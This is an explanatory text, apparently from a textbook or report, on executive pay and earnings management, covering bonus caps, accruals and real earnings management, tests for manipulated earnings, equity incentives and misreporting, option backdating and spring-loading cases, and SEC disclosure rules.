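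One problem is limited liability, because a company can rarely make a manager pay for a bad year. On the straight line above, earnings of $4.00 would produce a bonus of minus $1 million. If the board sets the minimum at zero, the manager can again gain from a big bath. Reporting $3.50 and then $5.50, rather than $4.00 and then $5.00, would raise the two-year bonus from $2 million to $3.5 million. The board could raise the whole line by $1 million, but it would then pay an extra $1 million every year unless it cut the salary. Jensen accepts that people with mortgages and tuition bills need a minimum income. He suggests a bonus bank, which holds back part of each bonus and deducts later losses from the balance. This helps only if the balance is large enough to cover the loss.

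A cap limits how much a bonus plan can cost, which helps the board budget when hundreds of employees share the plan. Jensen recommends that companies simulate the payouts before choosing how steeply bonuses rise with performance. He also warns that removing a written cap achieves little if managers expect the board to make the formula less generous after a large payout, because they will hold back before they reach that point. Healy suspected that some of the companies without a written cap had an informal one.

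A straight-line bonus plan also pays for luck. Fannie Mae's managers did not cause the fall in interest rates that lifted profits in 2001, but without a cap they would have collected much larger bonuses for it. Jensen replies that luck and talent are often hard to tell apart, and that jealousy and pride partly explain why companies impose caps. Fannie Mae's cap held only partly. Staff proposed a special award, and the directors asked what management had done to deserve it other than benefit from the market. After the controller's team spent a weekend preparing a case for the award, the board gave executives shares worth a further 20% of their bonuses.

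## Managing reported earnings, from accounting judgement to fraud

Fannie Mae's executives received their maximum bonuses for 1998 mainly because the company postponed an expense. Managers can also raise reported earnings by changing accounting estimates, running the business differently, or recording transactions that never took place.

### Finding three cents a share

The chief executive in the earlier example expects earnings of $4.47 a share and gets no bonus below $4.50. If the company has 100 million shares, the chief executive needs another $3 million of profit, ignoring tax.

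One way to raise reported profit is to lower the estimate of bad debts. Suppose customers owe a company $300 million at the end of the year, and experience suggests that they will never pay 3% of it. The company should record an expense of $9 million. If the finance staff assume 2% instead, the expense falls to $6 million and profit rises by $3 million, although no extra cash comes in. The next year, customers still fail to pay $9 million, and the company has to record the other $3 million. This is called accruals-based earnings management, and its effect on profit reverses once the true figure is known.

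Real earnings management means changing actual business decisions to change reported earnings. Cutting $3 million of advertising raises this year's profit by the same amount but may reduce later sales. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) illustrate this in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* with a $10 cut in spending that reduces the next year's sales by $15. They assume that managers were already spending the right amount, so any cut loses more than it saves, and doubling the cut more than doubles the damage.

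The finance staff could also record a $3 million sale to a customer who does not exist. That customer will never pay, so the company must write off the debt the next year or invent another sale to hide it.

The table assumes that the company would otherwise earn $500 million the next year and that the advertising cut does as much damage as in the illustration.

| Move | This year's profit | Next year's profit | Two-year total |
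|---|---|---|---|
| None | $447 million | $500 million | $947 million |
| Lower the bad-debt estimate | $450 million | $497 million | $947 million |
| Cut advertising | $450 million | $495.5 million | $945.5 million |
| Record a false sale, then write it off | $450 million | $497 million | $947 million |

An optimistic accounting estimate and a false sale can have the same effect on reported profit. Of the three methods, only cutting advertising makes the company poorer, leaving aside any penalties for fraud.

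A manufacturer can also raise its reported profit by making more than it sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and sells a million units. If it makes a million, all $10 million counts against that year's profit. If it makes 1.25 million, the fixed cost per unit falls to $8, and only $8 million counts against profit. The other $2 million is recorded as part of the value of unsold stock, so reported profit can rise even though the company has spent more on materials and storage. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs of real earnings management among companies that reported small annual profits. Further tests suggested that these companies were trying to avoid losses rather than responding sensibly to business conditions.

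Large frauds often start from a real transaction. WorldCom, an American telephone company, treated ordinary running costs as investments, which let it spread them over many years. The copier maker Xerox recorded revenue from equipment leases in ways that broke accounting rules. After the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, sued Xerox in 2002, the company cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2001 by $1.4 billion. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) notes that Xerox's chief executive exercised more than $20 million of options while those profits were inflated, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

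### Estimating what managers chose

An outsider cannot see that the finance staff changed an estimate from 3% to 2%. Researchers can calculate a company's total accruals, roughly its profit minus the cash from its operations, but most accruals are legitimate. A growing company is owed more by its customers, and a company with many factories records more depreciation.

The Jones model, which the accounting scholar Jennifer Jones published in 1991, tries to separate these normal accruals from the rest. Bergstresser and Philippon use this version:

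TA = a0 + a1(1/A) + a2ΔREV + a3PPE + e

TA is total accruals, ΔREV is the change in sales, and PPE is property, plant and equipment before depreciation. Each is divided by A, the company's assets a year earlier. Researchers estimate the coefficients a0 to a3 from thousands of companies and use them to predict each company's accruals. They call the difference between actual and predicted accruals, e, discretionary accruals.

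Suppose a company has assets of $1 billion, property and equipment of $500 million, and sales growth of $100 million. If a2 is 0.1, a3 is −0.08 and the first two terms are negligible, the model predicts accruals of 0.01 − 0.04, or −3% of assets. If actual accruals are −1% of assets, the difference, 2% of assets or $20 million, is the estimate of discretionary accruals.

That $20 million may have nothing to do with manipulation. A company that wins a large customer by offering longer credit will also have unusually high accruals. The model can also miss manipulation, because recording a sale early raises ΔREV and therefore the accruals the model treats as normal. A common variant subtracts the growth in unpaid customer bills from sales growth. This catches more sales that were recorded early but makes honest sales on credit look suspicious.

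The size of discretionary accruals, the part the model can't explain, also suggests that the model misses a lot. Among companies with assets below $1 billion in Bergstresser and Philippon's data, total accruals averaged 8.9% of assets, ignoring sign, and discretionary accruals averaged 8.1%. Either managers were choosing almost all of their accruals or the model explained very little. Gerakos and colleagues describe a similar objection by the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who doubts that academics can detect distortions from public data when auditors with far better information apparently cannot.

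### The missing small losses

Researchers also look for gaps in the distribution of reported earnings. If only luck and ordinary business conditions determined reported profits, the number of companies should rise smoothly from small losses to small profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few American companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They found the same pattern around the previous year's earnings, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases.

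Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected in *Earnings Management?* that researchers may create the gap when they prepare the data. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide earnings by the share price or market value. But investors usually pay less for shares in loss-making companies. Suppose one company loses a cent a share and trades at $0.50, while another earns a cent and trades at $5. Dividing by price turns the loss into −2% and the profit into 0.2%, so the loss is now ten times as far from zero as the profit. Shifts like this leave a gap where small losses should be. Samples can also leave out more loss-making companies than profitable ones, for example when they include only companies that analysts follow.

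Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the gap remains in unscaled earnings if the width of the chart's bars suits the size of the companies. In their data, the typical company had a market value of $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and nearly $2 billion in the largest. A bar that is narrow for a large company is far too wide for a small one, so using a single width can hide the gap. When they adjusted the widths for size, they found significant gaps in the three larger groups and inconclusive results for the smallest. Degiannakis and co-authors (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a test that does not depend on bar widths.

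Burgstahler and Chuk also cite a study by Gilliam and colleagues, in which the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The law followed the scandals at Enron and WorldCom and made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. Gilliam and colleagues found no matching change in the effects of scaling and sample selection. The gap's disappearance is therefore hard to explain if those effects had produced it.

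The balance of evidence therefore favours Burgstahler and Dichev, but the gap alone does not show which companies manipulated their results or how. Some of the gap may come from planning. LSE Business Review's *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses* (2016) describes research in which companies also avoided small losses when setting their own earnings targets.

### Does equity pay lead to misreporting?

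Shares and options give managers a reason to inflate earnings, since higher earnings can raise the share price before the managers sell. Evidence that earnings were manipulated does not show whether pay caused the manipulation, so researchers have tested the link by comparing managers with different amounts at stake.

Bergstresser and Philippon measured a chief executive's stake in the share price by dividing the gain from a 1% rise in the price by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. A chief executive with $30 million of shares and options would gain $300,000, so with $900,000 in salary and bonus the ratio would be 25%. In data from 1994 to 2000, smaller companies with high ratios had larger accruals, whether positive or negative. After adjusting for company size, age, industry and other differences, accruals were larger by 2% of assets at the 75th percentile of the ratio than at the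 25th. The link was about a fifth as strong in companies with more than $1 billion of assets.

Chief executives also exercised more options in years when accruals were high. The extra options were worth about 0.022% of the company's market value, or $1.1 million at a $5 billion company. This fits deliberate inflation of earnings better than the first result, because it concerns high accruals specifically. Fast growth could still explain part of both results, since growing companies tend to have high accruals and use a lot of equity pay.

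Other researchers studied restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. Kedia (2003), in *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, examined 224 companies that restated their accounts because of irregularities. Those that made large downward corrections had previously granted their top executives about 50% more options than companies of similar size in the same industry. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that misreporting was more likely when a chief executive's options were more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts, or salary and bonus.

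Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew (2006) compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with companies that it had not, and found no consistent link between executives' equity incentives and the alleged fraud. Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker (2010) paired chief executives who worked in similar circumstances but had different equity incentives. They found no sign that stronger incentives led to more accounting irregularities, and some evidence of fewer.

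*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) offers a partial explanation. Earlier researchers had mostly measured delta, the change in a manager's wealth when the share price changes. But misreporting also makes the share price riskier. The paper cites an estimate that companies lose an average of 38% of their market value as a result of SEC enforcement. A high delta increases both what a manager gains if the deception works and what they lose if it fails.

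Suppose misreporting would lift a $50 share price to $60 if nobody noticed and cut it to $31 if someone did. The table shows the effect on three managers, assuming the options are about to expire.

| Holding | Nobody notices | Someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 shares | gain of $1 million | loss of $1.9 million |
| 100,000 options, strike price $10 | gain of $1 million | loss of $1.9 million |
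| 100,000 options, strike price $50 | gain of $1 million | no loss |

At even odds, misreporting would on average cost each of the first two managers $450,000 and earn the third $500,000. Vega, the change in a manager's wealth when the share price becomes more volatile, captures this difference. It is high for options whose strike price is near the share price and close to zero for ordinary shares.

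Armstrong and colleagues tested whether delta and vega predict discretionary accruals, restatements and SEC enforcement. Delta predicted misreporting in ordinary regressions but not when they compared matched pairs of companies, which reproduces the earlier disagreement. Vega predicted it with either method. When they included both measures, only vega predicted misreporting. Misreporting also became more likely when a company's vega rose, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain the result.

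Options with strike prices above the current share price raise a similar problem, because their holders lose little on them if the share price falls. Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008) found in *CEOs on the Edge* that chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings when they held more such options and owned less stock.

These findings make options a more likely cause than share ownership, but do not settle the matter. In a further test by Armstrong and colleagues, the amount of equity pay and the built-in gains on options also predicted misreporting, so vega is not the whole explanation. Boards also do not grant options at random. A company entering a risky period might grant more options and also have more bad news to hide. Edmans and colleagues note that there are almost no natural experiments in which executive pay varied by chance.

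Options are now a small part of most pay packages, but their decline may not have removed the incentive to gamble, because a manager whose performance shares are about to pay nothing also has little to lose.

### What finance chiefs say

Researchers can use surveys to ask about motives that accounts do not reveal. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked financial executives what their companies might do, within the accounting rules, if earnings looked likely to fall short near the end of a quarter. They received answers from 401 executives, mostly chief financial officers.

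| Action | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | 40% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 28% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21% |
| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | 20% |
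| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 8% |

Graham and colleagues also asked the executives about a project that would return 16% when the company's cost of capital was 12%. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if it would miss them by 10 cents a share. And 78% said they would give up some economic value to report smoother earnings.

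Bonuses seemed to matter less than the share price or managers' reputations. Only 40% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks helped employees earn bonuses, while 82% said it supported the share price and 77% that it protected managers' reputations. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive explained. Several interviewees said that companies set bonus targets above analysts' forecasts, so meeting a forecast did not guarantee a bonus. But executives may also find it easier to admit caring about the share price than about their own pay.

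Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) later asked finance chiefs, in a survey for *Earnings Quality*, how many companies misrepresent their performance in a given year without breaking accounting rules. The 169 finance chiefs of public companies put the share at 18% on average. They thought the typical distortion was about 10% of earnings per share, and that about 40% of earnings management lowered earnings instead of raising them. For a company earning $5.00 a share, 10% is 50 cents, the full gap between threshold and target in the invented bonus plan. The finance chiefs were giving opinions about other companies, because Dichev and colleagues doubted that managers would be frank about their own. Individual guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

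### From estimates to business decisions

The executives' preference for managing earnings through business decisions rather than accounting estimates may partly reflect the survey's timing. Graham and colleagues conducted it soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, when changing an estimate had become riskier. One finance chief pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge its ordinary business decisions.

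Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that accruals-based earnings management had grown steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, then fallen, while real earnings management had been declining before the Act and rose afterwards. Other researchers found a similar shift when companies adopted clawbacks, which let them take back pay that managers had already received.

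If managers had only replaced one method with the other, companies should still have avoided small losses. The gap at zero disappeared, which suggests that this kind of earnings management became less common overall. Gerakos and colleagues add that comparisons over time depend on how well researchers measure each method. Discretionary accruals and cuts in advertising are both hard to identify, and an error in measuring either could look like a shift from one method to the other.

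One study looked for earnings management by examining how earnings reverse. A flattering accounting estimate should lead to a higher accrual expense later, while a harmful spending cut should reduce later cash flow. The study compared suspect companies, whose profits rose slightly without any growth in sales, with companies whose profits and sales both rose. For each dollar of profit, the next year's profit fell by about 14 cents more at the suspect companies than at the others. The reversal appeared in both cash flow and accruals, which suggests that managers had used both methods.

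Quarterly results looked different. When Gerakos and colleagues compared companies that met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent with companies that missed by one or two cents, they found evidence only of accruals-based management. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which executives facing a quarterly shortfall strongly preferred real decisions. Gerakos and colleagues argue that managers can do little to change a company's operations in a few weeks. Executives may also be more willing to admit cutting a budget than changing an estimate.

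### Fraud that nobody detects

Restatements and SEC cases cover only the misreporting that someone discovered. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much goes undiscovered in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), using the 2002 collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny.

Suppose investigators found fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, which faced extra scrutiny, and at 1% of other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, investigators would normally be catching at most a third of it. The share caught would be lower still if some fraud at the former clients also went undetected.

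Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. On that basis, they estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 14%. Their definition of fraud covers more than false accounts. The estimate also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which some readers may doubt after Enron.

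If most fraud goes undetected, studies that compare companies caught misreporting with supposedly honest ones would count some fraudulent companies as honest. This would make the effect of equity pay on misreporting look smaller than it is, unless investigators were more likely to examine companies whose managers held many options.

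## Option grant dates: backdating and spring-loading

False accounts can raise the price at which managers sell their shares. Managers with options also gain if the strike price, at which they can buy shares, is lower. The strike price is normally the market price on the day of the grant, so recording the grant on a day when the share price was low can be worth a lot of money to them.

Backdating means recording an option grant as made on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. A board might grant its chief executive 100,000 options on a day when the shares trade at $50. If the company records the grant as made three weeks earlier, when the shares traded at $40, the strike price drops to $40 and the options start with a built-in gain of $1 million.

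| Share price when the executive uses the options | Gain with the true date | Gain with the false date |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | nothing | nothing |
| $45 | nothing | $0.5 million |
| $50 | nothing | $1 million |
| $75 | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |

The other shareholders bear the cost, because the company receives $4 million for the new shares instead of $5 million. Backdating also undermines the purpose of the option, since the chief executive can collect $1 million even if the share price never rises.

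Avci, Schipani and Seyhun (2016), in *Ending Executive Manipulations of Incentive Compensation*, quote the finance scholar Jay Ritter on a grant to Steve Jobs. Apple announced on 19 January 2000 that it had granted Jobs options on 10 million shares a week earlier. The strike price was $87.19, the lowest closing price in two months, and the shares had since risen to $106.56. Ritter valued the difference at almost $140 million, assuming a 70% chance that Jobs would eventually use the options. Apple later admitted that it had chosen many grant dates in hindsight, and that some documents showing board approval on those dates were fabricated. Jobs exchanged the options for restricted stock in 2003 without using them.

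### Why companies hid the real date

A board that wants to pay its chief executive more can openly grant more options or set a lower strike price. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, gives several reasons boards avoided this, citing the pay consultant Paul Dorf. Option plans limit how many options a company can grant, and shareholders dislike both large grants and discounted strike prices. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company also had to record an expense if the strike price was below the market price. Backdating gave executives the discount without any of these obstacles.

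Backdating usually broke the law because it was concealed. In the example, the company should have recorded the $1 million discount as an expense, so leaving it out overstated profit. The company might also have claimed tax deductions that Congress allowed only for options without a discount. *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants* (Heron, Lie and Perry, 2007) adds that many shareholder-approved plans prohibited a strike price below the market price on the grant date. The SEC and the Department of Justice treated hiding the discount and misstating the accounts as fraud.

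A company could legally backdate options if its option plan allowed it, it told shareholders, and it handled the accounting and tax correctly. Most of the companies in the scandal had not met these conditions. But not every wrong date was meant to deceive. Bickley and Shorter (2008) note in *Stock Options*, a report for Congress, that some cases came from careless paperwork or ignorance of the accounting rules.

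### How researchers discovered backdating

In 1997 the economist David Yermack published a study of 620 option grants to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after a grant, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. Yermack concluded that executives were arranging to receive options shortly before good news, a practice now called spring-loading. Delaying a grant until just after bad news is called bullet-dodging.

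David Aboody and Ron Kasznik (2000) examined 2,039 grants that seemed to follow a fixed annual schedule. Such a schedule should have kept executives from choosing a grant date just before good news, yet shares still rose by almost 2% more than expected in the 30 days after the grants. Aboody and Kasznik inferred that executives were timing the news instead, by releasing bad news before the grant and holding good news until afterwards.

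Lie looked at 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002 and found a sharper pattern. In the 30 trading days before unscheduled grants, share prices fell by 3% relative to expectations. They then rose by 2% in the ten days after the grant and by almost another 2% in the next twenty. The pattern grew stronger over time, even though Yermack had already drawn attention to it.

Lie also found that the part of each company's return that came from movements in the whole stock market was unusually low before grants and unusually high afterwards. Inside information could not easily explain this, because a chief executive may know that the company is about to announce a large contract, but not that the whole market is about to rise. Choosing the grant date in hindsight could produce the pattern without any prediction, because a low point in the share price often coincides with a low point in the market.

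This also cast doubt on the earlier evidence about scheduled grants. Aboody and Kasznik had counted a grant as scheduled if it fell within a week of the previous year's date, which left a two-week window for choosing a favourable day. When Lie counted only grants within one day of the anniversary, the pattern disappeared.

Some researchers still thought that executives might be good at predicting the market. A change in the law made it possible to test this. Until August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the financial year to report a grant. From 29 August 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required them to report it within two business days. An executive who could predict the market would gain as much as before, but a company choosing dates in hindsight would have only two days to choose from.

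*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compares grants at large companies before and after the change. The table shows average returns beyond what market movements would predict.

| Period around the grant | January 2000 to 28 August 2002 | 29 August 2002 to November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days up to the grant | −5.6% | −1.0% |
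| Day after the grant | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| 30 trading days after the grant | +3.7% | +1.0% |

Heron and Lie also compared grants made under the new rule by how quickly executives reported them. When executives reported a grant within a day, there was no significant pattern in share prices. When they waited two days, share prices dipped on the grant date and rose the day after. The pattern was strongest and lasted longest when executives missed the deadline, as they did for about a fifth of the grants. Executives may have become more cautious in general because companies were under more scrutiny after Enron, but that would not explain why the pattern depended on the reporting delay.

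The issue received little public attention until November 2005, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an SEC investigation of the software company Mercury Interactive. Investigators had found 49 grants with dates chosen in hindsight. Most commentators still thought only a few companies were involved. On 18 March 2006 the *Journal* published "The Perfect Payday", which named several companies whose executives had received options on suspiciously favourable dates. By November 2006 more than 170 companies had come under suspicion, according to Heron and colleagues.

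### Estimating how many grants companies manipulated

A grant can precede a price rise by luck, so researchers cannot detect manipulation just by counting such grants. Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, compared each company's return in the 20 trading days after a grant with its return in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, the differences should centre on zero, with about half of them negative.

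Let p be the share of grants that companies manipulated, and assume that returns were always better after these grants than before. The only negative differences then come from half of the honest grants. If q is the share of all grants with a negative difference:

q = (1 − p)/2, so p = 1 − 2q

In a sample of 1,000 grants with 432 negative differences, the estimated share of manipulated grants would be 1 − 2 × 0.432, or 13.6%. Heron and Lie estimated the same overall share for 39,888 grants between 1996 and 2005. The rate was higher among unscheduled grants with a strike price equal to the market price, where backdating was possible and profitable.

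| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled, with the strike price at the market price | 18.9% |
| The same kind, before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| The same kind, from 29 August 2002 | 10.0% |
| From 29 August 2002, reported on time | 7.0% |
| From 29 August 2002, reported late | 19.9% |

The estimate also includes spring-loading and honest grants that boards made because the share price had fallen. Both seem to have had little effect, since the estimate was only 0.3% for grants reported within a day. The method can also miss backdating. If a share price has risen steadily for two months and a company backdates a grant by one month, the rise before the grant date could still be larger than the rise after it.

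Before the rule changed, the estimated rate was 32.0% at technology companies and 20.1% elsewhere. It was also about twice as high at companies with very volatile share prices as at those with steady ones. This fits the incentive, because choosing a grant date in hindsight is worth more when the price swings widely.

Heron and Lie estimated that nearly 2,300 of the 7,774 companies in their data (29.2%) had manipulated at least one grant. By late 2006, investigators and reporters had identified only about 170. A pattern across thousands of grants can show that backdating was common without proving that any particular company did it.

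### How backdating spread

John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Ryan Whitby reported in 2009 that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that already backdated. The increase was about a third of the average probability of backdating. Directors may have spread the idea from one board to another, but companies that share directors may also be alike in other ways.

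Outside advisers may have helped too. In a 2003 lawsuit that Heron and Lie describe, the chipmaker Micrel alleged that its former auditor, Deloitte & Touche, had approved a plan to set strike prices at the lowest share price in the 30 days after a grant. Heron and Lie found signs of manipulation among clients of all five of the largest audit firms. Before the 2002 rule, the estimated share of grants that were manipulated ranged from 17.4% at clients of PricewaterhouseCoopers to 24.0% at clients of Arthur Andersen.

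### What happened to the companies and executives

The largest settlement involved William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth. In December 2007 he agreed to return about $419 million in options and other benefits, on top of about $200 million in options he had already surrendered, and to pay a $7 million fine. Bickley and Shorter note that he neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

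Criminal cases were harder to win. Gregory Reyes, the former chief executive of the network equipment maker Brocade, was the first executive to stand trial over backdating. The SEC alleged that the practice had inflated Brocade's net income by about $1 billion in 2000 alone. A jury convicted Reyes in August 2007, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2009 because a prosecutor had falsely told the jury that Brocade's finance staff did not know about the backdating, although some of them had told investigators that they did. A second jury convicted Reyes in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and fined him $15 million.

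The chipmaker Broadcom had to correct its accounts by more than $2 billion. Its co-founder Henry Samueli pleaded guilty to lying to the SEC, and prosecutors charged the other founder, Henry Nicholas, and the former finance chief, William Ruehle, with fraud. In December 2009 a federal judge threw out Samueli's plea and dismissed the backdating charges against Nicholas and Ruehle after finding that prosecutors had intimidated witnesses.

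These reversals were based on the conduct of prosecutors, so they do not show that the companies' accounts were correct. Backdating cases were also hard to prove because directors, lawyers, accountants and personnel staff might all have handled a false date, and prosecutors had to show that a particular defendant meant to deceive. Andrews (2018), in *How CEOs Reinvented the Dating Game Scandal in Stock Options*, counts 12 convictions, five prison sentences and almost $1 billion in fines and civil settlements across the whole scandal.

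### Fixed dates and well-timed news

After the scandal, many companies began granting options on dates fixed well in advance. This stops managers from picking a date in hindsight, but they can still try to lower the share price before the grant.

Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, found evidence that some chief executives lowered their company's share price before scheduled option grants. Across about 1,500 companies, shares returned 1.9% less than expected in the 90 days before a scheduled grant and 1.1% more in the 90 days after. At companies that were hard to value, such as fast-growing technology firms, the figures were −3.5% and +3.4%. Andrews reports the researchers' estimate that the average chief executive gained just over $100,000.

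Daines and colleagues also looked at how managers might have moved the price. At companies that granted many options, announcements tended to lower the share price before the grant and raise it afterwards. Earnings forecasts and accounting choices that moved profit to a later quarter followed the same pattern. Some companies appeared to raise research spending before a grant or delay investments until after it. Daines thinks this may be worse than backdating, which overpaid executives but did not give them a reason to postpone good projects.

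Quigley, Hubbard and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended Consequences*, studied the wording of press releases issued around the time of 1,753 option grants. In the 45 trading days before a grant, share prices fell by 2.24% relative to expectations. The average grant gave options on $6.41 million of shares, so a strike price lower by that much is worth about $143,500. Companies also published an average of 1.14 negative press releases in the six weeks before a grant, compared with about one in other six-week periods.

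The press releases can explain only a small part of the fall. Quigley and colleagues linked each additional negative release to a return about 0.5 percentage points lower, so an extra 0.14 releases would account for about 0.07 points of the average 1.31% fall over those six weeks. That link might not be causal, since real bad news would produce both negative press releases and a lower share price. Only 51 of the 460 chief executives with several grants had at least two grants before which the price fell by more than 2% and after which it rebounded by more than 2% within 30 trading days. The average may reflect a minority of managers who time the news and many who do not.

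Avci and colleagues argue that manipulation, including backdating, remained widespread. They examined more than 1.3 million grants to executives and directors between 2008 and 2014 and found that share prices beat the market by about 6% in the 90 days after a grant. Executives still reported about 10% of the grants late.

This evidence is weaker than that from the studies above. Avci and colleagues subtracted only the return of the whole market, and nearly three quarters of their companies were worth less than $1 billion. If small companies did better than large ones in those years, share prices would appear to rise after any date. The results also fit backdating poorly. Shares rose by about 6% after grants that executives reported on time, but by only 4 to 5% after grants they reported up to 60 days late. The rise was larger, at about 8%, only after grants reported more than 60 days late,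 which made up fewer than 2% of the total.

### The law on spring-loading

A spring-loaded option has a true grant date and a strike price equal to the market price, so the company has no false date to hide. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner and from 2025 its chairman, defended the practice in July 2006, arguing that a board that knew good news was coming could give an executive the same value with fewer options.

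A Delaware court took a stricter view in February 2007, in a shareholder lawsuit against directors of the meat company Tyson Foods. The court held that directors can breach their duty of loyalty if they know good news is coming and grant options before it to evade a minimum strike price that shareholders have approved. Shareholders must therefore show both that knowledge and that intent. The court allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether Tyson's directors had acted this way.

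In July 2020 the photography company Kodak granted its chief executive, Jim Continenza, 1.75 million options. The next day it announced that the American government planned to lend it $765 million to make ingredients for medicines. Kodak's shares closed at $2.62 on the day of the grant and at $33.20 two days later. The options had strike prices from $3.03 to $12, all above the market price on the grant date, but they were briefly worth about $50 million on paper. The loan stalled within weeks and the share price fell back. A law firm hired by Kodak's board found no lawbreaking, but criticised how the company had handled the grants.

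The SEC responded to spring-loading with accounting guidance and disclosure rules. In November 2021 its staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 120, which covers companies that grant shares or options while holding important unpublished news. Under the bulletin, a company whose shares trade at $50 and that expects an announcement to lift them to $60 should consider using a price above $50 when calculating the grant's expense. This makes the cost of spring-loaded grants more visible but does not prohibit them.

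In December 2022 the SEC adopted Item 402(x), a disclosure rule that most companies first had to follow in 2025. Companies must describe how they time option grants around important unpublished news. They must also list any options they granted to top executives between four business days before and one business day after publishing such news or a quarterly or annual report. For each grant, they must give the strike price and the percentage change in the share price when the news came out.

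This would expose a grant like Kodak's, but not a gradual decline before a scheduled grant. In the data from Quigley and colleagues, only 0.29 percentage points of the 2.24% fall came in the last 15 trading days. The rule also leaves out restricted stock and performance shares, which now make up most long-term pay. Their recipients can also gain from a low price, because boards often set these grants in dollars. A $1 million grant buys 20,000 shares at $50 but 25,000 at $40, which are worth $1.25 million when the price returns to $50.

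Avci and colleagues propose that companies spread each year's options evenly over every trading day. A chief executive with 100,000 options would receive 400 on each of 250 trading days. Pushing the share price down by $5 for one day would gain the executive only $2,000. Keeping it down by $5 all year would still be worth $500,000, but would also reduce the value of any shares the executive already owned.

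## Vesting dates and short-term decisions

Managers want a low share price when they are about to receive options and a high one when they are about to sell shares. Suppose a chief executive has 100,000 shares vesting in March and sells them at once. Pushing the price from $50 to $52 for that month brings in an extra $200,000, even if the price later falls below $50. A chief executive who must keep the shares for ten years gains nothing from a temporary rise and bears part of the cost of whatever caused it.

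Economists long doubted that managers' interest in the short-term share price would lead to bad decisions. If investors see through inflated earnings, a manager cannot raise the share price by harming the company. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers sacrifice the future mainly when they own too little stock or misunderstand what moves its price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice the future even when investors are not fooled.

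### Stein's model

In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors therefore treat high earnings this year as some evidence of high earnings in later years.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by spending less on existing clients or charging prices that will eventually drive customers away. The first projects the manager gives up return little more than the company's cost of capital. Each further dollar borrowed means giving up a better project, so it reduces next year's earnings by more. Investors cannot see how much the manager borrows.

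Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year without any borrowing. Every year, as investors expect, its manager borrows $10 million from future earnings, which reduces the next year's earnings by $12 million. The company then reports 100 + 10 − 12, or $98 million. Investors add back the $2 million to get $100 million, so the manager has not misled them about the state of the business, but the owners still lose $2 million a year.

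If the manager stopped borrowing, the company would report $88 million, because it would still bear the $12 million cost of the previous year's borrowing. Investors, still expecting $10 million of borrowing, would conclude that the underlying business had earned $90 million. If they treated a fifth of the shortfall as lasting, they would lower their forecast for every later year by $2 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that would reduce the company's market value by $20 million.

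A manager who kept every share would accept this, since giving up $10 million now avoids a loss of $12 million next year. But a manager who plans to sell more than about 3% of their shares does better by borrowing again. Investors cannot end the problem by trusting the accounts, because if they expected no borrowing, a manager who secretly borrowed $10 million would raise the market value by $20 million. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer honest accounts but the manager always has a reason to depart from them.

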